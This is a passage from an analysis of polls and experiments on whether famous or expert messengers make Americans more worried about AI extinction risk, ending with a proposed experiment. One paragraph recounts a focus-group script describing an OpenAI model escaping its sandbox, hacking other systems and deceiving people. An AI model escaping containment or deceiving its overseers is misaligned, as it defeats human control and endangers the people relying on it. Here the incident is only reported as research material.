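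The second study had 350 American participants, again with 50 for each item. An article in *The Economist* raised the ranking of AI for 52% of the participants who read it, and two Fox News items did so for about 30%. The Observatory noted that more than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist* to some degree, compared with under two-thirds for Fox. It also suggested that well-known people and professors had made the items from CNBC, CNN and *Time* more effective. Those three items each raised the ranking for 48% of their group, only two people fewer than *The Economist*.

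Two articles in *Time* show why trust is a weak explanation. One, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item in the study. The other, by Otto Barten, the Observatory's founder, and Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by only about 4. Because the magazine was the same, the difference must come from the writers, the text or chance.

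Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70% among the 89 people who completed both surveys. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

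Soares is far less famous than Hawking or Hinton, so a speaker evidently does not need their level of fame to change a newcomer's views. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had just listened to one of its authors. They may have been unusually open to the argument, or reluctant to disagree with him.

### Tests of an appeal to authority

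In 2024 AI Impacts, which also ran the surveys of AI researchers, compared an appeal to expert opinion with other arguments and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll, estimated the chance that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered. Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

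The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising the estimates, behind even a control argument that was presented as a reason to fear AI but contained only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music. The author found this striking because people so often cite experts to justify concern about extinction.

One AI Impacts reader suggested that participants may have first given higher figures than they really believed, then anchored on the experts' figure and moved towards it. In the argument, experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but the median participant had started at 11%, and the average was 24%. On this account, a participant who went from 11% to 5% was deferring to the experts and had come to see the danger as smaller. The result would then be evidence that citing experts does persuade people, and would count only against quoting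 a figure lower than the audience's own.

The poll cannot confirm this, because each of the eleven arguments in the main round had only about 45 readers and most people did not change their estimates. Overall, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. People who entered their answers with a slider changed them more often in both directions, probably because they could not find the same number again. AI Impacts itself described the poll as small and scrappy. A better test would give some people the experts' opinion without a number, and others a number well above most participants' first estimates.

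YouGov's second poll of April 2023 contained another test, this time with random assignment. A third of the respondents were asked only whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 57% did. Another third first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 61% supported it. The last third also read the critics' reply, and 60% supported the pause. With about 330 people in each group, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. The second version also gave a reason for the pause in addition to naming its supporters, so even a larger gap would not have isolated the messenger's effect.

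The most careful experiment on messengers concerned a different claim, about how AI affects the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short favourable or unfavourable text on this topic from either a scientist or a journalist, and the fifth read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance.

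Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how much each text shifted their ratings compared with those of the group that read nothing.

| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message moved opinion by 20 to 30 points, while the choice of messenger changed it by two points or less. Brodeur and colleagues measured many other outcomes, including support for regulation, and the messenger affected only one, whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. When researchers test that many outcomes, one difference will often appear by chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference.

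This is good evidence that attributing a text to a scientist does not automatically make it more persuasive, but it is weaker evidence about Hinton and Musk. The journalist in the experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger was famous or gave up anything by speaking. People may also find it easier to believe that data centres use a lot of electricity than that machines will escape human control, and they may consider the speaker more carefully when a claim seems hard to believe.

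### How far people trust AI scientists

The scientists' advantage would also depend on whether the public trusts people in their field. A study published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2025 compared how a representative sample of Americans viewed AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that AI scientists scored 2.97 on a five-point scale of trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists. Opinions hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

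People may therefore give less weight to a warning attributed to "AI scientists" than to one from climate scientists. But people distrusted AI scientists because they thought them imprudent, and Hinton and Bengio were saying much the same about their own field. People who hold that view have less reason to distrust the scientists who share it. The warnings may even have lowered AI scientists' scores by leading the public to think that the people building AI could not control it. The study did not include questions about named scientists or compare them with entrepreneurs such as Musk.

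It also found that political ideology explained only 2–7% of the variation in opinions about AI, compared with 31% for climate science. Its lead author, Dror Walter, said that AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". By September 2026, worry about AI had begun to divide the parties, so a messenger who persuades one party may now put off the other. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

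### Company heads, a real incident and everyday harms

That seems to have happened in focus groups in July and August 2026. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions on dials as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

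In the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a story about Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. In Engagious' account, a model from OpenAI had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable effect on both conservatives and liberals, who no longer saw catastrophe as mere conjecture.

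This fits the view that people are more easily convinced by what AI does than by who warns about it. But participants who had never heard of the incident still had to rely on a messenger, because they knew of it only from the script. Between the rounds, Engagious also dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. The listeners were different too, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the incident. The first script also relied on company heads, whose motives people have long suspected. Hinton or Bengio might have done better with the same conservatives.

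Participants in the first round supported safety testing and the other proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners for those rules may therefore need neither a famous scientist nor the claim about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four random messages at a time and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The theme mattered more than how a message was presented, and appeals to consensus did worse than descriptions of concrete risks.

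Choosing between messages in this way measures what people would act on, which can differ from what they believe. A parent may accept that AI could end humanity and still be quicker to sign a petition about chatbots and children. That would also explain why Jain's voters expected extinction but voted on other things. The test did not pair the same message with different speakers, so it cannot show whether a better messenger would have made the extinction theme more effective.

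### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table ranks these studies by how much they can establish about the messenger, starting with the most informative.

| Evidence | Did the messenger vary? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Yes, at random | Naming a scientist instead of a journalist hardly matters for claims about AI and the environment |
| YouGov's pause question | Yes, at random, but together with a reason | Mentioning the signatories did not greatly change support for a pause |
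| AI Impacts | Only as one argument among eleven | Expert opinion is not a reliably stronger argument than others |
| Monmouth University's and YouGov's repeated questions | Yes, but so did AI and the news | No large and lasting rise in worry followed the scientists' warnings |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Yes, but so did the text | People change their answers straight after a warning |
| Engagious | Yes, but so did the script and the listeners | An idea for a proper experiment |
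| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | Which messages people say would move them to act |

The polls are weaker evidence than the experiments because they cannot isolate a cause, but they are the only evidence here about what happened to American opinion in 2023. None of the experiments, including Hoes and Gilardi's, compared a celebrity with an AI scientist giving the same warning about extinction.

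### The missing experiment

The experiment would be simple. Researchers would write one short warning, for example that machines more capable than people might escape human control, and show it to a representative sample, attributing it at random to Hawking, Musk, Hinton, the head of an AI company, or nobody. The version without a name would provide the neutral comparison that Hovland and Weiss's experiment lacked. The researchers would not need to invent quotations, since all these people have said something close to this in public.

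Recruiting enough people would be the main expense. Suppose that 45% of people who read the unattributed warning are worried afterwards. The researchers would need about 390 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the unattributed warning and a named version, at the usual significance level. For a five-point difference, they would need about 1,560 for each version, or 7,800 across all five, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments. With groups of 50, the Observatory could reliably detect only very large differences.

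The researchers should also ask participants whether they recognise the name, and how expert and trustworthy they think the person is. If Hinton did better than Musk, these answers would help show whether people were responding to his knowledge or to his apparent lack of a motive. A second survey four weeks later would show whether the advantage lasted, since a similar advantage in Hovland and Weiss's experiment had almost disappeared by then.

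Half of each group could also watch a current AI system carry out a difficult task before reading the warning. Researchers could then compare the effect of the speaker with the effect of seeing what AI can do, and test whether one depends on the other. For example, people might believe a scientist's warning only after seeing a capable AI system.

Even this experiment would measure only how people react to the names today. Hinton now has a Nobel Prize, and Musk has founded an AI company and allied himself with Donald Trump, so Americans may react to Musk's name very differently than they did in 2014. Almost all participants would also have heard the claim before.
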